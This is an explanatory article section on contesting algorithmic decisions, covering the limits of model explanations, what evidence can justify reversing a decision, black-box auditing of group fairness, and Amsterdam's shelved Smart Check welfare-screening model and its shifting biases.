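### What can justify changing a decision

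*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that explanations will do little to help people judge whether a decision was wrong. People usually find fault with a model by comparing an explanation with common sense. For example, a rejected loan applicant may learn that someone with an almost identical file was approved, and object that similar people should get the same decision.

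If that principle is right, the lender made a mistake in one of the two cases, but perhaps it should have refused both. The principle can also fail, since a lender may have good legal reasons to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that explanations of this kind, even combined with correct intuitions, show at most that the model is wrong somewhere near the case.

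The paper reaches the same conclusion about two other methods. LIME fits a straight-line approximation to the model near the case, and might show that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval. Anchors looks for conditions under which the model makes the same decision for nearly all nearby cases. LIME supports the weakest conclusion, that some nearby probability is wrong, which may not affect any decision. The paper analyses Shapley values in less detail, but warns that even the counterfactual version depends on the model's output for cases far from the applicant, and so cannot reliably reveal an error nearby.

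Most models make errors somewhere, so such a finding is weak evidence about one person's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing the decision by the organisation's own standards.

The simplest argument against a decision is that an input was wrong. If an applicant proves that the lender recorded the wrong income, and the model approves the loan with the correct income, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To make this argument, applicants must be able to see their data and run the model with corrected values.

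Conflicting models are a less obvious kind. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, and different choices can produce equally accurate models that disagree about particular people. Suppose a lender trains 20 such models, and 14 refuse an applicant while 6 accept. Whatever decision the file really warrants, at least 6 of the 20 models are wrong. A model chosen from them at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant:

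minimum chance of error = the smaller of the share that accept and the share that refuse

The formula assumes that the inputs are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. It gives only a lower limit. If all 20 models refused, that limit would be zero, even though they could all be making the same mistake.

The last kind is relevant evidence that the model never considered. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce early drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, with ideal predictions, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the school has no model that takes drafts as input, so the student has to persuade a person.

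How strong the evidence has to be depends on what the person is asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, which requires a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough evidence to replace the decision. They use the triggering standard, which is partly why they see more value in counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues do.

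A proven error in the inputs that reverses the result meets the overturn standard. A 14-to-6 split among equally good models seems a better reason to review the refusal than to overturn it, because it shows that the refusal depended partly on chance but not that the applicant should have got the loan. New evidence could meet either standard, depending on how conclusive it is. An anomaly in a nearby case may not justify even a review unless that case is very close to the applicant's.

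### Whether the system fails for a group

A fault that affects a whole group may be invisible in any single file, and it is also difficult to find by adding up explanations. When Wang and colleagues tried to rank language models by fairness from their explanations, no explanation method consistently did as well as measuring the bias directly on a sample of 200 to 500 comments. Within one class of models, direct measurement produced exactly the right ranking.

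Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, design audits for someone who can query a model but not look inside it. They measure the largest gap between groups in the model's average output. If a lender's model accepts 60, 50 and 35 percent of applicants from three groups, the gap is 25 percentage points, and the audit also identifies which group is worst off. The gap depends on both the model and who applies, so the auditor needs a sample of the real population.

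Their method compares people across groups and finds the parts of the population where the differences are large. It does not divide anyone's score among factors or reconstruct the whole model, which the owner might want to keep secret. A modified version still works if the owner changes some answers to hide differences, as long as the chance that the owner corrupts any one answer stays below one half.

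Such an audit can show that a model treats groups differently, but not how often it is wrong about each group. Measuring that requires someone to investigate the cases and record what they find.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did this for Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for closer investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined and reported on the project in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave the reporters several versions of the algorithm, according to the article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

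Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, so its score was an exact sum of terms. It used 15 factors and selected applications with a score above 0.56. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the algorithm showed which data led to each selection. These data covered the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and any earlier benefits. One official then checked whether the application merited investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

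The 15 factors did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background, so even a perfectly accurate breakdown would not have listed them, whatever the model's effect on these groups.

The city found the differences by checking outcomes. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it selected, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model.

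| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly selected, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly selected, as a share of those who merited no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly selected, as a share of those selected | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model with different weights on past cases. Among cases that had merited investigation, for instance, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. The retraining almost removed the difference between Western and non-Western applicants on the chosen measure, but it made the model less fair to full-time parents.

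The city next piloted the retrained model on live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, while the register lists it as April to July. The model's bias had reversed. It now wrongly selected Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. It was barely better than the old process at finding applications that merited investigation. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

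Some of the excess investigations probably came from the threshold. More than half of the cases in the training data merited investigation, whereas the old process had selected only about 7 percent of applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced selections, but Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The breakdowns could have been correct for every application, because each described only how the model had scored one person, not whether selecting that person was justified.

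The results were also hard to reproduce. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the retrained model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions stayed the same.
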